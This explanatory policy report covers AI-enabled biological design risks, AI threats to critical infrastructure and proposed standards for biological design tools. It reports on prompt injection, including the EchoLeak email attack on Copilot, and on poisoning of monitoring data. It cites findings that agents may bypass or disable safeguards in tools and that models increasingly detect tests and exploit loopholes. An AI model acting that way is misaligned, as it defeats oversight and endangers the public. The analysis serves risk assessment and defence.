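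The experiment did not measure how much of this was due to AI. A PREreview reviewer of the early version praised the laboratory work but complained that it lacked baselines. If the researchers had also made 285 variants by some simpler method, they could have counted how many of those survived. Perhaps none would have, and the success could then be credited mostly to the models. But some might have, since biologists can already make altered versions of a known phage. So although the 16 phages are good evidence that the models can design viable phages, they are rather weak evidence of uplift over existing methods. Chan and colleagues also cite later work in which Evo 2's viable phages stayed close to known sequences.

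The developers of the Evo models excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, called this commendable but pointed out that further training on pathogen data could partly undo it. They consider it an open question how easy that would be.

Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that researchers can't say whether the first signs of an ability to design viruses mean that the full ability is six months away, a year away, or further. She was also unsure how training data translate into capability, including whether a model would need data on a given virus or could extrapolate from related ones. This matters because the National Academies committee proposed watching for new datasets as the leading sign of new capabilities, and that sign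 may come late if models can extrapolate well.

### How many tools could be misused?

One phage experiment is weak evidence about design tools in general. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to survey them all in a Global Risk Index. The version that Chan and colleagues cite covers 1,107 tools, while *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) gives a figure of 1,131. The tools' developers work in 76 countries. The index team sorted the tools into eight categories, from protein engineering to laboratory automation, and assessed 57 of the most advanced in more detail. They gave each of the 57 a score that combined how useful its capabilities would be for misuse, how mature it was, and how available it was.

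RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, information that vaccine developers also want.

Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 highest-concern tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and that the index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. Developers were apparently not holding back the riskier tools, perhaps because they hadn't assessed them or because academics tend to publish everything.

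The index's 23% figure covers only 57 tools, which the team chose because they were advanced, though people often quote it as the share of all biological AI tools that are dangerous. The share among all 1,100 or so could be far lower. The ratings are judgements about what a tool could contribute, meant to identify candidates for hands-on testing. They don't measure whether a malicious user would do better with the tool than with older methods. The ratings also become outdated quickly. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and most of the 57 were less than 18 months old when the team studied them. RAND is now building an observatory that would rate new tools as they appear.

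### Does automation remove the physical bottleneck?

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that AI adds much risk. They argue that information was never the main obstacle, because someone still has to make and test a biological agent. The National Academies committee found that design tools do not necessarily make this easier. Whatever the trial with novices shows about AI, it supports the sceptics on the difficulty of laboratory work. Even with a stocked laboratory, unlimited attempts and eight weeks, 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core tasks.

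The counterargument is that robots may soon do the work that novices can't, and the committee accepted that automated laboratories could ease the bottleneck. The largest public demonstration so far came in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. A cloud laboratory is a room of robots that customers operate remotely through software. The goal was to make a harmless test protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell machinery instead of living cells.

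GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, software checked that the robots could physically carry them out, and the robots ran them and measured the output. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes. The best recipe cut the cost of the protein by 40% from the previous record. The technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports that the yield rose by 27%.

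Other groups have automated different parts of the work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Nearly half of the novices without AI failed at the same kind of task in 2025. In another test, an OpenAI model wrote scripts that successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

The sceptics' argument is weaker than it was, but it still has some force. OpenAI acknowledges that the Ginkgo work involved one protein and one production system, and that experienced people still had to handle the reagents and improve the protocols. The work also suited automation unusually well, because a machine could measure success quickly and cheaply, thousands of times over. The National Academies committee found that even basic data were missing on the traits that would make a pathogen spread, and robots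 mixing liquids on plates won't readily supply those data.

Access to laboratory robots is a further limit. A person who lacks laboratory skills could in principle pay a cloud laboratory to run an experiment, but the company could ask who the customer is and what the experiment is for. The user's own skill would then matter less than whether such companies check their customers. Someone who owns the robots faces no such check, but at present the owner is likely to be a well-funded organisation with its own skilled staff.

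### Agents that operate the tools

It is useful to sort the evidence by whether AI helps novices or extends what specialists can do, but AI agents may make this distinction less useful. To use a design tool, a person has to know which tool fits the problem, prepare the input in the right format and type commands. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief is about agents that take over these steps.

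The agent would do work for a novice that used to require training in both biology and computing. For a specialist, it could run several tools in sequence and search far more designs than a person would have time for. The Forum also worries that an agent could rebuild a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or restore abilities that its developer had deliberately removed, which would make limiting access to the original less effective.

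AI agents can already select and operate several biological tools, at least for the initial steps, according to a RAND assessment from June 2026 that the Forum cites. The Forum also cites RAND experiments from July, which suggest that safeguards inside a tool won't be enough by themselves, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum expects agents to coordinate many tools across a whole project "in the near future". General-purpose models have also begun to design proteins directly. Chan and colleagues report that Claude autonomously designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs.

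The Forum calls its findings preliminary, and they rest largely on conversations with experts, many of them from its member companies. Neither the 2025 trial nor the index addresses the combination the Forum describes. In the trial, Hong and colleagues gave novices chatbots, and they state that their result may not hold when chatbots are combined with tools that automate laboratory work. The index team rated design tools one at a time. A trial that gave people with some biological training an agent, a set of design tools and access to a cloud laboratory would come much closer to the situation that worries the Forum.

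### How developers classify their own models

AI companies can't wait for such a trial, because they have to decide how to release each new model. Most of the leading ones have written frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. That year several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

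A company that "could not rule out" uplift has not necessarily found any. Under this rule, a lack of good evidence of safety is enough reason to add safeguards. The 2025 classifications are therefore compatible with the trial's finding of no significant difference. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds, so it couldn't rule out meaningful help either.

Anthropic's thresholds correspond roughly to the two claims about risk. The lower one concerns help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as having reached it. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and in November Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

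The classifications should also be treated with some care because the companies are grading their own products, and a higher grade means costlier safeguards and more refusals for paying customers. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A classification also doesn't show that the safeguards work. OpenAI has been offering up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service.

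## What can go wrong when infrastructure depends on AI?

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the guidelines on AI and critical infrastructure that Biden's order had called for. They sort the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or use those systems.

These categories describe what could happen but not how likely it is. Federal agencies had tried to assess the risks a few months earlier, without much success. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, examined the 17 risk assessments that the lead agencies wrote under the order. All 17 identified uses of AI, but only one addressed how likely any harm was, and none combined likelihood and severity into a level of risk. The agencies noted that they had only 90 days. The next round was due in January 2025, the month Trump revoked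 the order. The public evidence therefore consists mostly of individual incidents and laboratory tests.

### What operators use AI for

There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many operators let AI control equipment rather than use it for forecasts, maintenance or office work. Official descriptions suggest that direct control is still uncommon. According to PYMNTS's *US Issues Stark Warning on AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, the opportunities DHS saw in 2024 were in operational awareness, customer service, physical security and forecasting. Most of the uses near the machinery that CISA and ASD's ACSC list are also predictive. The closest to direct control on their list is a small model inside some modern controllers, which can balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Their list includes potential uses as well as established ones.

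The agencies also report that manufacturers are building AI into their equipment, and expect more devices that can change how a process is controlled. A utility might therefore get an AI controller just by replacing an old part.

Forecasting can also cause harm even when a person makes the final decision. If control room operators decide each afternoon how many power stations to run the next day, and always follow the model's forecast, the forecast in effect determines their decision. Pendleton and colleagues can therefore reasonably describe AI as becoming essential to managing the grid, even if it rarely operates a switch.

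### Attacks that use AI

Intruders often enter a utility through its office network. They then have to work out what is on the network, find a machine that connects the offices to the plant, get past its login, and learn enough about the equipment to misuse it. Each stage takes time and often specialist knowledge, and AI can save some of the time and provide some of the knowledge.

The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, draws on more than 350 files from the attack, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data.

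Once inside the office network, the attacker asked Claude to explore it. Claude had no background on the utility's industrial systems, but it picked out a server that passed data between the offices and the plant and rated it an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and ran an automated login attempt. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

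None of the techniques were new, but AI let the attacker work faster and with less expertise. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and toolmaking that would normally take days or weeks took hours. Dragos concludes that current models don't give attackers new ways to damage industrial equipment, but do make that equipment easier to find for someone already inside the office network. The password at Monterrey held, but that is little evidence that utilities with weaker passwords would be safe.

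A later laboratory test suggests that AI agents can go further than the Monterrey attacker did. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tried AI models on eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, which would give a utility's staff little time to notice. The test measured only what agents can do once they have a way in, so it doesn't show how often they would find one at a real utility.

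Many attackers don't need agents this capable. In July 2026, CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The attackers most often got in through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, according to Greig's *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (2026).

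Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, was one of the places affected. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* describes how an operator there found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The city drew on a backup tank and asked residents to save water, and within a couple of hours workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow.

Nobody has publicly established that AI played a part in the Braham incident, but CPO Magazine reports that, according to CISA, attackers on water systems often use AI tools to write the scripts that get them in. Controllers with no password were already easy to attack before AI. AI probably lets a small group attack more of them in a month while knowing less about each.

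The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group whose members include security vendors, held four roundtables on the subject with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the coalition published in November 2026, concludes that AI-enabled threats to operational technology are "no longer hypothetical". That is a fair description of attempted attacks, but there is still no public case of a successful attack on a plant that would clearly have failed without AI. CISA says none of the July attacks caused significant disruption.

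### Attacks on AI systems

An attacker can also tamper with the data a model uses to monitor machinery, without touching the machinery itself. Suppose a utility uses a model to spot failing pumps. The model learns the normal pattern for a healthy pump from past sensor readings, and raises an alarm when new readings differ too much from it. An attacker could alter the past readings so that the model treats a fault as normal, or alter the live readings so that an overheating pump appears healthy.

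Attackers can also exploit language models through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI assistant reads, such as emails or maintenance documents. The assistant may then follow those instructions instead of the user's.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers could use such manipulation to bypass safety measures. They also warn that operators often have to gather readings from many sites in one place to train a model, and that a thief could use this collection to plan more precise damage. The trained model may also retain measurements that operators would previously have discarded quickly.

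There appears to be no public record from 2025 or 2026 of an attack on an AI system that helped run a power or water network, but researchers have shown that such attacks can work on office software. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data when the user later asked it a question, even if the user never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak could expose documents but could not control physical equipment. At a utility that uses language models mainly in its offices, a similar flaw would most likely expose information, such as network diagrams, that would help with a later attack on the plant.

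The July attacks on water systems showed that outsiders can reach controllers, and some controllers now run small AI models or supply readings to larger ones. An intruder who can change a controller's settings can presumably also change the data those models receive. No one has reported that the July attacks targeted AI.

There may be no known cases because attackers don't bother to deceive a model when a default password lets them control the pump directly, especially if the model only gives advice. Or such attacks may have happened unnoticed. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor its control networks. He is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells that monitoring. Even so, an operator that doesn't monitor its network would have trouble telling a manipulated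 model from a bad one.

### Failures of design and use

A model can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose a water utility trains a model to predict demand, so that it can fill its tower overnight when electricity is cheap. Then a large factory opens, or a summer is hotter than any in the records. The model's forecasts look as precise as before, but they are based on conditions that have changed, a problem engineers call drift. The utility can detect drift by comparing the forecasts with actual use, and then retrain the model. Otherwise, the tower may run low on the hottest days.

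CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that too many false alarms from a model distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. They add that recovery takes longer when engineers can't tell why a model made an error. Language models sometimes make up plausible information, and the agencies judge that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

In the agencies' worked example, a fictional company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, hoping to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the agencies name there is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would usually cost more, and is more likely if the company saves money by cutting the routine inspections that would have caught it.

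Clear public cases of an AI design failure interrupting a utility's service are also hard to find. The failure of Amazon's cloud on October 20, 2025 involved ordinary automation and no AI model, but it shows how automated software can disable a service it is meant to maintain. Amazon uses software to keep the internet address records of a database service up to date, and runs several copies of it in case one breaks. By Amazon's account, one copy fell behind and overwrote a new record with an old one. A clean-up step then deleted the old record, which left the service with no address. The software couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to restore it by hand. Websites and apps in many countries were disrupted for hours.

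Here each part of the system worked roughly as its designers intended, and the fault came from the timing between the parts. Running several copies, meant to make the system more reliable, helped cause the failure. A utility that connects an AI model to existing automation also adds a part whose interactions with the others are hard to test in advance. A model is usually harder to understand than a program that updates address records.

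### Why errors matter more in operational technology

A utility can't undo an overflow or a burst main. Some control loops run in milliseconds, so an AI system that is accurate but sometimes slow may be useless or dangerous in them.

Infrastructure equipment is often much older than the software people want to connect to it. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, that some of these systems have been running for decades and were never designed for modern threats. A water plant may have no convenient time to stop for a security update, unlike an office that can restart its computers overnight. According to Strand, some systems can't be separated from the rest of the network without serious operational trouble. He agrees with all the OT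 Cyber Coalition's recommendations but complains that operators needed them 15 or 20 years ago.

Old equipment also makes it harder to add AI safely. It often lacks standard data formats, so the operator has to add hardware or a network connection before a model can read its data, and every new connection gives attackers another possible way in. The plant might then keep this setup for twenty years, even though AI companies replace their models every few months.

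Braham recovered quickly because its workers could still run the pump by hand and had a tank of water in reserve. Not every operator could do this for long. The coalition cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Some of the others may manage for a day or two, or run part of the plant, and Braham needed only a couple of hours. AI isn't necessarily the reason so few could last longer, because plants have been automating for decades.

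AI will probably make the problem worse, however. Operators keep their skills by using them on ordinary days, so if a model handles those days well, staff will be out of practice when it fails, which is likely to be on a difficult day. New staff may never have run the plant without it. CISA and ASD's ACSC also worry that people who rely on a model will miss dangers the model doesn't detect. A person assigned to check the AI is a much weaker safeguard if they depend on it.

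### Dependence in both directions

AI depends on power, water and communications, so a failure in one of these services can disable the AI that a utility relies on to restore it. Suppose an electric utility uses a model in a distant data centre to forecast demand and schedule repair crews. If a storm damages a power line and a telecommunications cable, the utility may be unable to reach the model, or the model may shut down when the data centre's backup power runs out. The utility then loses both forecasting and scheduling while it is trying to restore power.

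The effect of a network failure depends partly on where the model runs. A small model inside a controller keeps working. But CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection, so a cut cable could disable equipment that used to work offline.

Data centres can also disturb the grid that supplies them. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Demand fell by around 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down. The organisation that drafts US grid reliability standards published a review in January 2025. The data centres' protective equipment worked as intended, and no AI model caused the problem. But such swings can get larger as the AI industry concentrates more computing in one region.

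Krejsa argues in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* that data centres' demand for electricity is unprecedented, but that it is also paying to modernise the grid, a benefit no other infrastructure sector has. Whether the grid ends up more fragile may depend on how much of that money goes into resilience rather than only into capacity.

Pendleton and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to protect against its risks, and that a handful of companies supply most of it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The July attacks fit the comparison well, because most of them exploited a connection added for convenience. The comparison fits less well where a model only gives advice, since an operator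 can stop taking the advice if its staff still know how to manage without it.

### An illustration of shared dependence

The danger of relying on a few suppliers is easy to underestimate because the average number of failures doesn't reflect it.

Suppose a hundred utilities each use a model to forecast the next day's demand, and each model fails on one day in a thousand. If the utilities all buy the same model, all hundred forecasts will fail on the same day, whereas different models that fail independently would usually fail on different days.

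If the models fail independently, the chance that a particular ten all fail on the same day is 0.001^10, or 10^-30. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten utilities out of a hundred. Multiplying these two numbers by the chance that the other ninety models work gives about 1.6 × 10^-17. The chance of ten or more failing is almost the same, because larger groups add only about 1%. The average wait for such a day would be more than ten thousand times the age of the universe.

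| | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with at least one failure | About 35 a year | About one every 2.7 years |
| Chance that ten or more fail on a given day | About 1.6 × 10^-17 | 1 in 1,000 |

If a hundred utilities each use an AI model that fails one day in a thousand, sharing one model makes failures rarer than using different ones, but each failure affects all hundred. An individual utility's risk of a failure is the same either way, so it has little reason to avoid the popular supplier, even if everyone would be safer with more variety.

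Simultaneous failures are worse because utilities depend on each other's spare capacity. A power company that underestimates demand on a cold morning can buy electricity from its neighbours, but if all hundred make the same mistake, they will all try to buy at once.

A shared supplier may still be the better choice if its model is good enough. Suppose a hundred utilities with separate models would each have a failure one day in a thousand, while a shared model would fail only one day in ten thousand. Sharing would cut the average number of failures by nine tenths, but about once every 27 years all hundred utilities would fail together. The shared model would be worse overall if a hundred simultaneous failures did more than ten times as much harm as a hundred separate ones. That could easily be true for power companies on one grid, but it may not be for small water systems that each have their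 own tank.

Real suppliers fall somewhere between the two worlds. A shared model may work in one town and fail in another because the local data differ, and models from different companies can fail together if they use the same weather forecast or run in the same cloud. Finding out how independent a hundred utilities are therefore requires tracing what each supplier depends on, not just counting suppliers.

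### Weighing the benefits

AI may help with this tracing. The US Energy Department is using it to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). In late 2024, DHS listed more everyday benefits, including preventing blackouts, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

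Defenders can also use the speed that helped the Monterrey attacker. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has built a system called ALOHA, which adapts known attacks to a particular plant's equipment and runs them repeatedly to find gaps in its defences. In a test on a simulated water treatment plant, preparing a defence against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours (PNNL, 2026). Reconstructing such an attack would typically have taken weeks. However, the laboratory was testing its own product, and a utility still has to fix the gaps ALOHA finds, which may take far longer than three hours at a plant that can't easily stop.

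These uses carry less risk than automatic control because people can check the results before anything physical happens. Predictive maintenance is similar as long as the operator keeps inspecting the machines. But much of the saving from AI comes from cutting inspections and staff, which a plant relies on when the model is wrong, so an operator that keeps them has a safer system but saves less.

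## What would standards for biological design tools require?

No government appears to have a binding standard specifically for biological design tools, but there are fairly detailed proposals, mostly from academics and non-profit groups. They cover what data developers train a tool on, how they test it before release, what safeguards they build in, and who they let use it. These measures depend on each other. For instance, excluding dangerous data from training achieves much less if anyone can download the model and train it further on that data.

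### Does leaving out viral data work?

The developers of two prominent tools have tried excluding potentially dangerous biological data from training. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences from the training data of ESM3-open, the public version of its protein model, along with sequences from the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Both models then did poorly on tasks involving the kinds of viruses left out. When researchers prompted Evo 2 for viruses that infect humans, it produced only random DNA, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*.

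But anyone who downloads a model can train it further. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on genomes of viruses that infect humans. They then tested whether it could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, although its training data did not include that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the retrained model scored 0.59. The original did no better than guessing, and a specialist tool scored 0.8. The retrained model also predicted the sequences of unfamiliar human viruses somewhat better than the original did, but not significantly better than a version retrained on viruses that infect bacteria.

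This recovery was modest, and nobody could say what share of the lost ability it represented, because there is no version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses left in. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for ESM-2, a family of protein models, by training versions with and without viral proteins at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

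Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the largest version of the model worse at ranking viral mutations by their effects. The correlation between its rankings and laboratory measurements fell by an average of 0.124, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses. The effect of filtering grows with model size, and models with 150 million parameters or fewer showed no significant loss on this task. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed, so filtering has very little effect on researchers outside virology.

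Filtering was also cheap to reverse. Further training on viral data restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. That figure excludes the work of finding suitable data, but most of the relevant data are public. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as a way to slow or deter misuse, not to block it. Retraining a model has historically taken time and skill, and coding agents may now supply some of the skill.

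### Controlling new data

If public data can undo filtering, governments could try to keep the most sensitive new data from becoming public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for this purpose. These don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | Type of information | Proposed control |
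|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with download logs and limits on volume |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity, hardware keys and watermarked data |
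| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as how easily a virus spreads or how severe its disease is, for families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, and a secure environment with further tracking |

The secure environment at the top two levels is a computer system where researchers run their code on the data and take out only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records in England. For biology, the operators would also stop users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, since the weights contain much of what the model learned.

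Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into precise rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Unlike most US oversight of research, the rules would apply to private companies as well as government grantees.

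Data that are already public would stay open. Copies exist all over the world, so restricting them now would burden honest researchers without taking the data away from anyone else. This leaves a large gap in the short term, because public data were enough to restore the models' abilities in both retraining experiments. The controls would matter more if future models need new laboratory measurements, which are expensive to produce.

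It isn't clear that the framework's data levels will work as intended. They are based on the assumption that a model learns more about dangerous traits from measurements of how a virus behaves than from sequences alone. The ESM3 and Evo 2 experiments removed sequences from the training data, so the best evidence concerns BDL-1 data, and the case for the stricter levels is more theoretical. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They call the levels hypotheses and would revise them if models could generalise well from large amounts of a limited type of data, such as sequences.

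Models might also make up for restricted data by learning from data that stay open, and Maiwald and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the losses stayed largely within those families, so the models had not compensated by learning from other viruses. However, further training on measurements of non-viral proteins, which a viral filter would leave in place, closed 63% of the filtered model's gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also concludes that filtering data may not be enough by itself. Restricting data on a virus family would probably make models worse at predicting that family, but the effect might not last.

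Restrictions could also slow urgent research. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, so that laboratories could share data in real time. This exemption would help less in the first days, before officials have recognised an outbreak as significant, and it wouldn't make up for the time scientists could have spent training a model beforehand. Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed response times and a right of appeal, because committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide. Black and colleagues add that models that perform poorly on viruses may be less useful for designing vaccines.

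Some proposed data standards are meant to make biological data easier to use in AI rather than to protect it. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, a bipartisan bill, would give NIST two years to define what makes biological data ready for use in AI. Some federally funded researchers would then have to produce data in that form. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, says in its summary, *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026*, that researchers lose time cleaning up incompatible datasets. It also fears that China will overtake the United States. The commission's summary includes no restrictions on who may use the data.

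The two kinds of standard could conflict, since consistent formats also make hazardous data easier to train on. But a laboratory that has to label a dataset for NIST could record its Biosecurity Data Level in the same paperwork, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect their scheme to improve data quality for legitimate users.

### Testing a tool before release

The most developed proposal for the later stages comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) ask developers to place each tool at one of four risk levels. The developer starts from a list of ways someone could misuse that type of tool and judges how much this particular tool would help. The level may go up if the developer trained the tool on new experimental data, if it can produce working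 designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

Carter and Butchello recommend thinking about this before training, when a developer can still change the data or plan for restricted release. Ideally biosecurity experts would take part, but many developers have no access to them.

A model's risk level can also change after its release. NTI's example of low risk, the second of its four levels, is a general sequence model that nobody has tested in the laboratory. Evo 2 roughly fitted that description when it came out. Researchers later made working phages with the Evo models, when anyone could already download Evo 2. NTI treats this kind of laboratory confirmation as a reason for a higher level.

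Measuring the risk is harder than listing it. Developers normally score a model on the accuracy of its predictions, but Black and colleagues doubt that this is the right test for misuse. Someone trying to cause harm can tolerate many failures, so a model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces a working, unfamiliar design could be more worrying than an accurate one that stays close to known sequences. Black and colleagues want tests that are designed to rule out a particular harm with reasonable confidence and that work on many models, so that results are comparable.

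No such tests seem to be ready. Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmarks exist for translating a protein model's scores into biological risk, and they present their own results as evidence about ability, not danger. A standard written today could require a developer to conduct and document an assessment, but setting a pass mark would be difficult.

Rating tools one at a time also misses what they can do together. Black and colleagues call this the "daisy-chain" problem, because one tool's output can become another's input. A tool that looks harmless alone may supply a missing step when used by the kind of AI agent that worries the Frontier Model Forum. A developer can hardly test every combination, particularly with tools that don't exist yet.

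### Safeguards inside the tool

A developer can build checks into a tool, such as a filter that rejects requests involving a high-risk pathogen. But anyone with a full copy of the tool can remove the checks, and the developer can't recall the copies. For riskier tools, NTI therefore prefers hosted access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and users send requests through an application programming interface (API).

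Hosting lets the developer maintain the filters and see how people use the tool. Even simple monitoring can help, such as noticing that one account sends far more requests than others. The developer can then ask the user for an explanation or refuse further output. Hosting can also widen access, because a small laboratory may not have the computers or expertise to run a large model. But hosting does not restrict the use of tools already public.

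Watermarks such as SynthID Bio and FoldMark, which is for protein-generating models, are meant to make designs traceable after they leave the tool. One way to mark DNA is to choose among the several three-letter combinations of bases that stand for the same amino acid. A tool can make these choices in a pattern that encodes an identifier, without changing the resulting protein. If the DNA later turns up in an order or an investigation, someone who can read the pattern can tell where the design came from.

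A watermark doesn't prevent anyone from making a dangerous design, and a design without one may come from an older tool. Bloomfield and colleagues, who also propose watermarking sensitive datasets, warn that it is technically hard to keep watermarks intact through editing, synthesis and laboratory work. They add that watermarks must be hard to fake, or someone could plant one to incriminate an innocent laboratory.

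NTI has also recommended that tools attach to each design a signed record of how it was made, and that they screen designs before releasing them. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) knew of no published system that did all this, so they built BioFirewall, open-source software that checks an AI agent's plan for editing a human genome. Based on what the edit would insert, where, and whether children would inherit the change, BioFirewall allows the plan, refuses it or flags it for review. A DNA supplier sees only the ordered sequence, so it can't check most of these things.

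The results are promising but preliminary. In a test on harmless stand-ins for toxins, the project's best classifier caught 72% of them, with a wide uncertainty range of 43% to 89%, and wrongly flagged about 1% of the safe sequences. The released software uses a simpler method. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but all the plans came from three templates. Ali and colleagues leave screening for pathogen sequences to DNA suppliers, so their software would complement synthesis screening but not replace it.

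### Checking the user

Under NTI's framework, the checks on a user depend on the tool's risk level and the kind of access. Hosted access to a tool above the lowest risk level requires the same checks as a full copy of a tool one level lower.

| Risk level and example | Who may have a full copy | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
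| 2. General sequence model, untested in the laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Designs variants of a virus used to deliver gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4. Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

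Suppose a university laboratory wants to use a level 4 tool that predicts how mutations change a dangerous virus to design a vaccine that will keep working as the virus evolves. The laboratory first asks for hosted access. The developer checks the lead scientist's email address and confirms that she belongs to the university. Because the tool is high-risk, someone also calls her or looks at her government identification, and checks her publications or conference record. She explains why she needs the tool and, if a short course on preventing misuse exists, takes it.

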